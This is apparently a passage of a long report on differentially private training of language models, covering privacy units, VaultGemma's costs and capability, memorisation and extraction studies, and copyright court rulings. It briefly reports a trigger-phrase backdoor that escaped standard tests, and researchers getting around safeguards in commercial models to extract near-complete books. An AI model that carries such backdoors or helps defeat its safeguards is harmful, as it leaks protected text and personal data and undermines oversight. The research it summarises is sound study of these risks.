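Che and colleagues also show that protection depends on both how often a secret is repeated and how hard it is to guess. Ignoring δ, an attacker with one guess succeeds at most 1 percent of the time if a secret that appears in k copies has at least 1.44kε + 6.6 bits of unpredictability. For ten copies at ε = 2, that is about 35 bits. A random nine-digit number has about 30 bits, which is too few, while a long random password has far more than enough. Many private facts, such as whether someone is pregnant, have only a few possible values, and people discuss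 them in many places.

### Whether private facts have boundaries

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that a larger unit would not solve this problem. In their example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks about custody of the children and later tells Charlie. If the unit is everything Alice wrote, Bob's messages still reveal the divorce. If it is every conversation Alice took part in, Bob's conversation with Charlie still reveals it. They also found a real case in emails from the energy company Enron, where an employee had sent a colleague his wife's social security number to arrange insurance. His wife did not work there, so a guarantee for the people who wrote the emails would not cover her.

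Their deeper objection is that privacy depends on context. They draw on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on whom it concerns, who sends it to whom, and on what terms. For example, a crisis counsellor may tell emergency services, but not a client's friends, that the client is in danger. Differential privacy doesn't account for this, because it limits the influence of each unit regardless of what the text says or who later reads the output.

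Sharing a secret widely does not make it less sensitive. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, leaked files on offshore companies, for a year before publication. The formal bound weakens with every person who repeats a secret, but the journalists' sources needed as much protection as if only one journalist had known. Brown and colleagues describe an ideal guarantee whose unit would be the secret. To provide it, a developer would have to find every mention of every secret, which is the kind of judgement about content that differential privacy was designed to avoid. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train only on text that people meant to be public. Consent from individual users would not be enough, because one user cannot consent on behalf of someone else who holds the same secret.

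*How to DP-fy Your Data* offers a partial reply: the guarantee weakens gradually. If someone has two accounts in a system that protects each account at ε = 1, that person's total is 2. If five relatives each mention one family member's illness, the total is 5, and an attacker who started with a one-in-a-thousand suspicion would still be in doubt. The reply depends on a small ε, however. At ε = 2 per account, the relatives' total would be 10, enough to make the attacker nearly certain. Nor does the reply help someone whom 300 journalists have written about.

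The guide also recommends testing finished models for leaks that the chosen unit does not cover. Such tests are useful but can miss leaks. Che and colleagues built a model that reproduced a planted text word for word after a special trigger phrase, and the usual tests, which measure how well a model predicts the text, did not detect the problem. This attack requires a dishonest trainer, but a buyer who relies on someone else's test may want protection against one.

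Brown and colleagues grant that any one person is better off with differentially private training. Their argument refutes the claim that a model "preserves privacy" in the everyday sense, but not the narrower claim that it memorises less of each unit. Their own remedy also depends on an unclear boundary, since they acknowledge that it is hard to tell which web pages people meant for unrestricted use.

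### Models that are private only in part

Many researchers have avoided choosing a unit of protection for web text by treating all of it as public. They train a model on it in the ordinary way and apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune the model, or train it further, on a smaller private dataset. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, object to calling the resulting model private.

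They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on its customers' messages with differential privacy at ε = 0.1. When a man named Peter W. types his name, the model fills in his phone number and address. The company replies that its guarantee holds because the details came from the web data GPT-2 was originally trained on. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 had memorised his contact details.

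Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can do harm by spreading personal details much further, even if someone else published them first, just as a person does harm by collecting a stranger's scattered public details and posting them in one place. Much of the material was also never meant for publication. GPT-2's training data included a chat log of several thousand messages, and the people in the chat probably did not know that anyone had recorded it.

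This objection concerns the label "private". A guarantee for customers' messages is worth having, and a company could state which data it covers. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that people would understand this limit, and fear that leaks from supposedly private models would damage trust in differential privacy elsewhere, including in the census. They offer no evidence of such damage, but surveys by Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles found that ordinary descriptions of differential privacy give people mistaken expectations.

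The VaultGemma team agrees with the objection and concludes that protection should start with the first training run. The team argues that a model is trained on most of its data at that stage and that later private fine-tuning does not erase what it has memorised. The danger is greater when a developer publishes the model's parameters, because attackers can then examine them directly. VaultGemma's guarantee therefore covers the web text itself, with a small gap because Google built the tokeniser without differential privacy.

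Private pretraining removes the contradiction in the Peter W. example if his details occur in only one sequence. Tramèr and colleagues had already called the question of which unit to protect in data from many sources a core open problem. They considered guarantees for single sentences insufficient unless the developer first removes all repeated references to each sensitive fact. The same condition applies to VaultGemma's sequences, although they are longer than sentences. Deduplication software can remove identical copies of a page, but not three people's separate accounts of the same event.

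Google's marketing describes VaultGemma less carefully than its engineers do. Google DeepMind's product page says that customers can use the model to train custom models that are "private by design" and that it "helps ensure privacy compliance". But the guarantee covers only Google's training text. A hospital that fine-tunes VaultGemma on patient notes without differential privacy has no guarantee for its patients.

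### Data with a clearer unit

The choice is easier when developers collect the data themselves. Chat logs are usually tied to accounts, so the developer can group each user's messages and limit their combined influence. *How to DP-fy Your Data* gives the example of a banking assistant. A customer may mention the same account number in many conversations, so a guarantee for each user would stop the model from memorising it, while a guarantee for single conversations would not.

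Messages between people are harder to protect because each belongs to more than one person. The guide describes a method that assigns each email to its sender and all its recipients, then keeps only a subset of emails so that no user is linked to more than a fixed number. Alice's guarantee would then cover her exchange with Bob, but still not Bob's exchange with Charlie. This extra protection requires the developer to discard some messages.

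Guarantees for users also change what counts as a large dataset. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how noise affects training at different scales. They write that their experiments best represent a fixed number of users who each supply an endless stream of text. The number of users then replaces the number of examples. A million messages from a thousand people count as only a thousand units, and the guide's minimum for private fine-tuning is tens of thousands.

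Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer kind of training, needs yet another unit of protection. A model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Zhao and colleagues wanted to hide whether any particular problem was in the training set. They had the model write eight answers to each problem and scored the answers against one another. Clipping each answer's gradient separately would let one problem move the total up to eight times as far as a single answer could, so they combined the eight into one gradient and clipped that. They believe theirs is the first differential privacy guarantee for this kind of training.

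The result is a guarantee of ε = 8 for each prompt. "The unit is a prompt, not a person," they write, and they advise grouping prompts by user to protect people. The difference is large when ε is this high. A teacher who contributed two confidential exam questions would have a total ε of 16, which allows an output to become nearly nine million times as likely as it would be without the questions.

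For medical notes, the natural unit to protect is the patient rather than the author, because a doctor writes about hundreds of patients and several doctors may write about the same one. Hospital records already link notes to patients, so the developer does not have to infer from the text whom each note is about. Protecting all the notes in one patient's file still doesn't cover information about her in other files, such as a mother's hereditary disease that also appears in her daughter's file.

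For corpora such as these, *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) describes an attempt to protect a model's outputs instead of its parameters, under a different definition of privacy. The system limits how much the generated text reveals about which records the developer used. The researchers made some versions of the model memorise a planted passage. An attacker could not tell whether the system was using one of those versions, but the system printed the passage about equally often whether it was or not. Hiding which version produced the text would not protect a patient whose diagnosis appeared in it.

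A guarantee for company records could protect either individual customers or the company itself. If a bank trains a model on customer files, each customer can be a unit, and a guarantee can keep the model from revealing much about any of them. But a secret of the bank's own, such as a planned merger, may appear in hundreds of memos by dozens of employees, so protecting it would require treating the whole company as the unit. The guide considers such large units for data pooled from many hospitals or businesses, and warns that tens of thousands of them would be hard to find. A company that trains only on its own documents has just one unit, and a strong guarantee for it would require the model to turn out almost as if it had not been trained on those documents.

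The argument that the guarantee does not fit the data is therefore strongest for web pages and for secrets that many people share. It is much weaker for chat logs and patient files, where existing records already supply a workable unit of protection, such as the user or patient. Developers who train on their users' conversations without a guarantee cannot explain this by saying they did not know whose conversations they were.

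## What a guarantee costs in computing and capability

A developer who has chosen a privacy unit still has to accept a weaker model, more computation, or both. If most of this penalty comes from slow software, engineers can remove it. People who think differential privacy was just too hard to use would expect this. But if the penalty comes from the noise that differential privacy adds, developers will have a reason to avoid the guarantee however good the tools become.

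### Why each step takes longer

Ordinary training doesn't compute a separate gradient for each example, because a chip can compute the sum for a whole batch in one operation. DP-SGD needs the length of each example's gradient in order to clip that gradient. For a model with a billion parameters, a single gradient contains a billion numbers and takes up about 4 gigabytes at standard precision. *How to DP-fy Your Data* calls clipping the slowest part of DP-SGD.

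Some software stores all these gradients and runs short of memory. Other software saves memory by computing each gradient twice, once to measure it and once to add it up, which takes longer. *FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that computes each gradient once and clips it in the chip's fastest memory. The paper compares this method with older tools on GPT-2 models, using one example per batch.

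| Tool | Speed on GPT-2 small, as a share of ordinary training | Speed on GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|
| Opacus (stores every gradient) | 32 percent | 43 percent |
| GhostClip (computes gradients twice) | 20 percent | 46 percent |
| BK (a faster relative of GhostClip) | 54 percent | 69 percent |
| FlashDP | 64 percent | 89 percent |

FlashDP trained a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on four A100 chips at 90 percent of the speed of ordinary training. It clips each layer's gradient separately, which earlier studies found about as accurate as clipping the whole gradient.

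Google's tools show a similar improvement. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that private training is nearly as fast as ordinary training for some models and takes more than twice as long for some image networks, with language models in between. The same tests found slowdowns of more than tenfold with Opacus. Results still depend heavily on the setup. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) timed an image model trained from scratch at 91 seconds per pass through the data with DP-SGD and 11 seconds without it.

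Good software has therefore removed most of the delay per example for language models. But FlashDP only speeds up the same noisy training. It doesn't reduce the damage that clipping and noise do to the model, or the number of examples needed to make up for it.

### What clipping and noise do to learning

Clipping can change the direction of a training update. Suppose the gradients from nine examples each push a parameter up by 1, and the gradient from a tenth pushes it down by 10. The average push is 0.1 downwards. If each push is clipped to a maximum size of 1, the average becomes 0.8 upwards. The largest gradients tend to come from the examples the model predicts worst, such as unusual text, so clipping reduces the influence of the examples from which the model has most left to learn.

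The noise is a bigger problem because DP-SGD adds it to every parameter. Its total length grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while the average of the clipped gradients is never longer than the clipping threshold. VaultGemma, Google's private model with a billion parameters, used a noise level σ of 0.614 and batches of about 518,000 sequences. Dividing by the batch size reduces the noise's total length to about 0.04 times the clipping threshold. With the same σ and batches of 1,024, the noise would be about 19 times the threshold, much longer than the average gradient, so private training needs enormous batches.

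The problem gets worse as models grow. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that the useful part of a gradient lies in a few directions, while the noise spreads over all of them. Developers usually tune settings such as the learning rate on a small model and use a standard rule to carry them over to a large one. That rule fails under DP-SGD because the signal's share of each update shrinks towards zero as the network widens. The paper derives a new rule that keeps this share constant and that worked in tests on several kinds of network, including GPT-2. The new rule should save developers many expensive trial runs, though the large model still needs large batches.

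### Trading computing, data and privacy

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* measures how the extra computing and the loss of capability grow. Its central quantity is the noise-batch ratio, the standard deviation of the noise in the average gradient. If the clipping threshold is 1, this is σ divided by the batch size. The researchers trained BERT models, which learn to fill in hidden words, with up to 778 million parameters and at 18 noise-batch ratios. They used privacy accounting to work out which combinations of batch size, dataset and ε would produce each ratio, so they could predict the results of many runs without carrying them out.

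The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is roughly

6 × parameters × batch size × sequence length × steps

With a fixed computing budget, a larger model has to train on smaller batches or for fewer steps. Developers accept this in ordinary training because small batches do little harm. Under differential privacy, small batches mean more noise, so the best model is much smaller. With 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with 10 billion in ordinary training. For ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio is between 1,000 and 100,000 training tokens per parameter, while the usual advice is about 20.

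More computing helps only up to a point. A larger batch dilutes the noise, but each example then appears in more batches, so the privacy accounting requires a higher σ. The researchers estimated where the benefit ends. The percentages in the next table are the probability that the best model typically assigns to the correct hidden token, calculated from the researchers' loss figures.

| Contributors | Operations beyond which more computing hardly helps, ε = 1 | Probability of the correct token, ε = 1 | Probability of the correct token, ε = 4 |
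|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.3 percent | 1 percent |
| 10 million | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 2 percent | 6 percent |
| 100 million | 5 × 10²¹ | 10 percent | 19 percent |
| 1 billion | 9 × 10²² | 26 percent | 29 percent |

More contributors can make up for a smaller privacy budget. In most of these estimates, having ten times as many contributors improved the model about as much as multiplying ε by 16. A developer with a billion contributors loses little model quality by choosing ε = 1 over ε = 4, while one with a million gets a nearly useless model at either setting.

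Weakening the guarantee is a poor way to recover capability, because much of the loss remains even at ε = 1,000, which gives almost no formal protection. At that setting, the best balance of model size and data still looked more like the one for ε = 1 than the one for ordinary training.

The choice of privacy unit also affects how much computing a guarantee requires and how much capability is lost. McKenna and colleagues suggest collecting data from a billion people to train a billion-parameter model efficiently at ε ≈ 10. VaultGemma could be trained at ε = 2 because its units were short sequences, and it had more of them than there are people alive. A guarantee for each person would leave far fewer units and require either more noise or a smaller model.

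These estimates come from one family of fairly small models and one collection of text. The researchers also found that, at the same noise-batch ratio, models sometimes trained better with smaller batches than with larger ones, which they could not fully explain. But when the VaultGemma team adapted the method to plan a different kind of model, their prediction of the final training loss was within 1 percent of the result.

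### What Google spent on VaultGemma, and what it got

Before VaultGemma, the largest models trained with differential privacy had hundreds of millions of parameters. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes VaultGemma as the first billion-parameter model trained this way from scratch. Google trained it on 2,048 of its TPU v6e chips. Each chip processed 64 batches of four sequences for every model update, and the run took 100,000 updates.

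Multiplying VaultGemma's batch size, sequence length and number of training steps gives about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion. That is about 27 times the 2 trillion tokens Google used to train Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same number of operations could have trained an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters.

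The team also shortened the training sequences to 1,024 tokens so it could use larger batches. The model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, lists the same limit for input, so users cannot enter a document longer than about two pages.

The *VaultGemma* technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B and the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. These are the scores on four of the report's seven tests.

| Test | Score from guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
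|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy school science) | about 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge, no options given) | about 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The gap is widest in general knowledge, where VaultGemma correctly answered fewer than a third as many questions as Gemma 3. Noise accounts for only part of it. Google trained Gemma 3 on newer data and partly by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger model's predictions. VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 data and most of that model's design. The report doesn't compare VaultGemma with an ordinary model of exactly the same size, data and training schedule, which would isolate the effect of privacy.

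The team estimates that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from "roughly five years ago". This is a little generous, because OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 in February 2019, six and a half years before VaultGemma came out. On the six tests with scores for both, each model scored higher on three. GPT-2 has 50% more parameters, which makes VaultGemma's result somewhat better than it looks. However, GPT-2 was OpenAI's leading model in 2019, while Gemma 3 1B was one of the smallest models in its family in 2025, so VaultGemma was much further behind the best models of its own time than the table suggests.

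In return, Google got a model that showed no detectable memorisation in the company's test. The team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even when the team allowed differences of up to 10 percent. If the true rate for such samples were above about three in a million, the test would probably have found a case. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some text.

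The benefit is smaller for text that occurs many times. Diwan and colleagues tested repeated passages and found that VaultGemma reproduced 7.6 percent of them exactly, while Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary model of about the same size, reproduced 10.7 percent. VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8 percent with five attempts per passage. Google's ordinary models have also memorised less with each generation because of changes to their design and training. Those changes carry no formal guarantee, but developers can make them without giving up six years of progress in capability.

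### Facts the model does not learn

VaultGemma's low score in general knowledge is partly a result of the guarantee itself. DP-SGD has to limit what the model learns from any one sequence, whether the sequence contains a rare fact about a protein or about a patient. Better algorithms could reduce any noise that the guarantee doesn't require, but none can let the model reliably learn an unguessable fact that appears in only one sequence while ε stays small.

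In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that such models make things up rather than leave out what they do not know. They asked models to write encyclopedia articles, split the results into single claims, and had another language model check each claim against Wikipedia. The table gives the average percentage of correct claims.

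| Model | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B (VaultGemma's data, twice its size) | 49.4 | 50.3 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 |

The most striking result is for science, where VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles written after 2020. GPT-2 had never seen these articles, while VaultGemma's training data probably included them.

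The likely reason is that noise makes a model less certain of the next word, so it chooses from more candidates, many of them wrong. Ramesh and colleagues measured this effect in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned with DP-SGD. They also found that private models could predict text better on average and still state fewer correct facts. The scaling laws forecast only how well a model predicts text, so they may understate the loss in capability.

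One experiment tested how often a fact must occur before a private model learns it, by training GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of imaginary countries. Without noise, one appearance in each of 15 passes was enough. At ε = 30, the model needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in all, and at ε = 13 it learned none of the facts even at that frequency. The thresholds would probably be much lower in a large training run. The experiment used a tiny dataset and only five facts for each frequency, while VaultGemma, which was trained with huge batches, did learn some facts at ε = 2.

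### The cost of private fine-tuning

Many developers would use differential privacy only to adapt an existing model to sensitive data. This takes much less computing because the private dataset is smaller and the model has already been trained on the language. In the image experiments mentioned earlier, private fine-tuning took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 8.5 times for training from scratch.

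The loss of quality can still be severe. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports how accurately two small models sorted news by topic and judged whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | ε = 8 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, news topics | 90 percent | 77 percent | 75 percent |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sentence pairs | 80 percent | 48 percent | 46 percent |
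| VaultGemma 1B, news topics | 91 percent | 84 percent | 83 percent |
| VaultGemma 1B, sentence pairs | 60 percent | 38 percent | 36 percent |

Guessing would get about 33 percent of the sentence pairs right, so VaultGemma learned almost nothing about that task from private fine-tuning. As in the scaling laws, weakening the privacy guarantee with a larger ε recovered very little of the lost performance. Other researchers have reported strong results from private fine-tuning, so these large losses may partly reflect the settings used in this experiment.

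New facts are also hard to add through differentially private fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9 to 37.7 percent. With ε = 16, the share reached only 33.8 percent, and with ε = 8 it fell to 31.6 percent, slightly below the starting point. The private models kept what they had learned before fine-tuning, so a company would at least not damage its original model. But a hospital would gain little by using this method to teach a model rare details from its records. It would be more likely to succeed in teaching the model the style of its discharge letters, because every letter shows the same pattern.

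A privacy guarantee requires the least extra computing and reduces capability the least when the private information is simple. Developers often train models on people's choices between two answers. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) presents a method that protects those choices at ε = 0.5, works on models with up to 32 billion parameters, and adds almost no training time. However, each choice is a single bit, which is much easier to hide than a page of text.

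### Whether a steady lag would be good enough

The VaultGemma team believes that further research can systematically narrow the gap. An optimist might add that private models could be useful even if the gap remains. If they stay six years behind, the private models of 2031 will match the ordinary models of 2025, which many people found useful.

That would help anyone who must choose between a private model and no model, but not a developer whose customers can buy from a competitor, because those customers will compare the private model of 2031 with the other models of 2031. The faster ordinary models improve, the more capability a lag of a given number of years represents. If the computing needed to reach a certain quality halves every year, a competitor without a guarantee could use about a ninetieth of the computing to match a model that lags by six and a half years.

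Small ordinary models have become very cheap to train. *Puro-2B* (Chen, 2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model that comes close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a well-known Chinese model, and cost less than $6,900 in computing. Anyone selling a differentially private model of that size has to compete with ordinary models that a university laboratory can afford to train.

The lag will stay steady only if private models improve as fast as ordinary ones, and there is little sign of this in 2026. No larger model trained from scratch with differential privacy seems to have appeared, and studies from September and November still used VaultGemma as their example. Measured against GPT-2, the lag has grown to almost eight years. Google also seems to have shifted its focus. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a conference talk by one of VaultGemma's developers, was about fine-tuning on companies'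 own data.

The computing and data required may explain why nobody has trained a private model much larger than VaultGemma. A private model with 10 billion parameters and the same ratio of tokens to parameters would need about 530 trillion tokens and 100 times VaultGemma's computing. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an ordinary model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for any one token and trains on 18 trillion tokens. The private model would take roughly 13 times as many operations as that run. It would also have to go through a dataset the size of VaultGemma's about 40 times, and each pass uses up more of the privacy budget. A developer could train for less time, but the model would be worse and lose some of the benefit of its larger size.

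Research is making private training more efficient. Choosing the model size and batch size by the private scaling laws can cut computing by a factor of 5 to 100 compared with a poorly planned run. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) found that a small change to GPT-2's design raised accuracy after private fine-tuning by up to 4.74 points. But a developer can make the saving from better planning only once, and gains of a few points do not offset a gap of 20 or 30 points.

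### How to tell if the gap is closing

The lag in years is easy to track by comparing the release date of each new private model with that of the oldest ordinary model that matches it on a broad set of tests. A fall from six and a half years to three would be real progress. ε, δ and the privacy unit have to stay fixed across these comparisons, because a developer could otherwise shorten the lag by weakening the guarantee.

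Developers could measure the extra computing more exactly by training pairs of models on the same data, one with differential privacy and one without, and finding the ratio of computing used to reach the same score. They would have to repeat this at several model sizes. Large private models would become a reasonable investment if the ratio fell as the models grew. If it rose, better results with a billion parameters would be a poor guide to what a leading laboratory could expect.

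Test scores should include factual accuracy, grouped by how often each fact occurs in the training data. A private model will always do badly on facts that occur once, as it should. It is more useful to test whether the model can learn facts that occur in a few dozen sequences, since much of the knowledge customers want from a model is about that rare.

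## What leaked training data costs AI developers in court and with regulators

A developer might accept the weaker model that differential privacy produces if memorisation did it more harm. Memorisation became a recognised risk in 2021, when Carlini and colleagues extracted verbatim training text from GPT-2, including people's contact details. Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT in 2023. Researchers have since recovered nearly whole books from models, and courts and data protection authorities have begun to rule on the legal consequences.

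### How much text researchers have recovered

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, repeatedly asked it to continue, and measured how much of the book it reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. They first had to get around safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a workaround.

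| Model | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 percent |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 percent |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 percent |

These are the best results from several settings. The researchers mostly chose books that an open model had already memorised heavily, and most of their attempts on eleven in-copyright books recovered 10 percent or less.

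Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, recovered text from books without including any of it in their prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of other books. After fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models reproduced passages, some over 460 words long, by more than 30 unrelated authors. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect, which suggests the text was already in the models and ordinary safeguards had only hidden it.

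The study's headline figure of up to 85 to 90 percent of a book counts any match of five or more words across 100 attempts per excerpt, so it should be read with care. Models that had trained on a different author reproduced an average of 49 percent of a book by this measure, but only about 3 percent in runs of 50 words or more. The evidence is much stronger for some famous books. GPT-4o reproduced 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs that long.

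Short matches are unreliable evidence of memorisation because a good model can guess common phrases. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares text from the training data with similar text the model cannot have seen. The open model OLMo 2 32B correctly completed about 7.5 percent of ten-token endings from Wikipedia articles in its training data, but also about 1.8 percent of endings from newer articles. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore the model guessing predictable text.

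The same comparison can also reveal memorisation that no one could extract in practice. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues found that a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token passage could be too high to explain by chance. That is about 29 percent per token, far better than guessing. However, no attacker could sample the model often enough to see the whole passage, so Cooper and colleagues would not call it extractable. But a court that treats memorisation inside the model as copying might not need to see the passage in an output.

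### What attackers can learn about people

Personal details are shorter than books and easier to extract. For *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers prompted GPT-J-6B, an open model, 5,000 times with an email header whose fields were all blank. The replies contained an average of 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails in the model's training data. The researchers checked the addresses against that data because models readily invent plausible ones.

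Membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data, is much harder. To test one of the best attacks, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). The attacker trains many comparison models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles.

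The attack's score is how often it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. When the attack used 128 comparison models and the target models had made a single pass through their training data, it always scored below 0.7, and it scored 0.55 against the billion-parameter model. Training a small model with two passes over half as much data raised the attack's score from 0.62 to 0.74.

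Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extraction, so a developer whose model resists membership inference cannot assume that it also resists extraction. Differential privacy limits both attacks, but developers can cite these results to argue that a model trained without it reveals little about whether most individual texts were in its training data.

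### What courts have decided

| Case | Court and date | Ruling | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | US district court, June 2025 | Training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not | Settlement for $1.5 billion |
| Kadrey v. Meta | US district court, June 2025 | Training was fair use on the evidence before the court | Judgment for Meta on training |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | High Court, London, November 2025 | An image model that stores no copies is not an "infringing copy" | Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025 |
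| GEMA v. OpenAI | Munich Regional Court, November 2025 | Song lyrics memorised in a model are reproductions | On appeal |
| GEMA v. Suno | Munich Regional Court, July 2026 | Training, memorisation and outputs all infringed copyright | Not final |

Fair use is the US exception that permits some copying without a licence. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the judges in both US cases noted the lack of compelling evidence that the models could output copies of the authors' books. The 2026 experiments show how later claimants might provide that evidence. Extraction is also an issue in lawsuits by the New York Times against Microsoft and by music publishers against Anthropic.

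The Anthropic settlement is the largest known cost in these cases. Differential privacy would not have prevented it, because the plaintiffs' remaining claim was about books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries.

A Munich case deals more directly with memorisation. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI argued that its model only reflects patterns learned from the whole training set. The court found this irrelevant because the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model", as translated in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). It also held that the European exception for text and data mining, which allows some automated copying for analysis, did not apply. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), and the case could reach the Court of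 Justice of the European Union.

GEMA's second case was against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. GEMA's staff and lawyers prompted the model with the original lyrics, title and style of six well-known songs, without describing the melodies. According to the court record, LG München I (2026), they entered each song's prompt between 4 and 176 times. GEMA then picked the outputs that showed the copying most clearly, and the court found that those outputs infringed copyright.

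The court ordered Suno to stop using the songs, both for training in the United States and inside the model in Germany. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000. Suno must also disclose its revenue from the infringing uses and pay damages in an amount the court has not yet set. A developer could probably afford a licence for six songs, but the court's reasoning could apply to any work that a claimant extracts from a model.

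The Munich court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still hold the work. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that this directly contradicts the London ruling. Getty had dropped its main claim about training, largely because the training took place outside the UK, so the London court did not decide whether training itself was lawful.

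In another European case, Like Company v. Google, an adviser to the Court of Justice concluded on 3 November 2026 that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights when it reuses their articles in real time. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the judgment as pending. Using differential privacy during training would not help a developer against that claim, because the chatbot retrieves the articles after training.

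### Why the guarantee suits copyright badly

Models tend to memorise works that appear many times in their training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hubble* by inserting randomly chosen book passages, biographies and other texts, each up to 256 times, into the training data of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the dataset. A password that appeared once was easier to recover after training on 100 billion tokens than on 500 billion.

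A privacy guarantee that covers single sequences is weakest for the works that models memorise most. The lyrics of a hit song fit into one of VaultGemma's 1,024-token sequences, but many websites print them, so they can appear in many sequences. Under the standard formula, the formal bound guarantees nothing once a text appears in thirteen sequences. An obscure novel that appears once is much better protected, but a model is also far less likely to memorise it.

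A developer could try to protect each work as a unit, but would then have to find every copy, quotation and altered version of it. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work by Shilov and colleagues showing that approximate copies also cause memorisation, so removing exact duplicates is not enough.

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* provides the best counterevidence. The study planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times each. An attacker who knew the text preceding each detail then tried to make the model produce that detail. The table gives the lowest tested number of repetitions at which the attack recovered at least half of the planted details.

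| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Clipping without noise | DP-SGD at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | None recovered |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | None recovered |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | None recovered |
| VaultGemma 1B | Never reached half | Never reached half | None recovered |

With 50 copies, the total ε is 250, which makes the formal guarantee worthless, yet DP-SGD still stopped every extraction attempt. The test used only 80 details, each repeated 50 times, so it could have missed rare leaks. It also involved short details in fine-tuning data, whereas VaultGemma reproduced some widely repeated passages from its original training data. The result still suggests that noise can suppress repeated text well beyond the point where the formal guarantee stops being useful. A copyright defendant might care more about that practical effect than about the guarantee, but would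 then have to compare DP-SGD with cheaper ways to reduce copying, such as filtering and removing duplicates.

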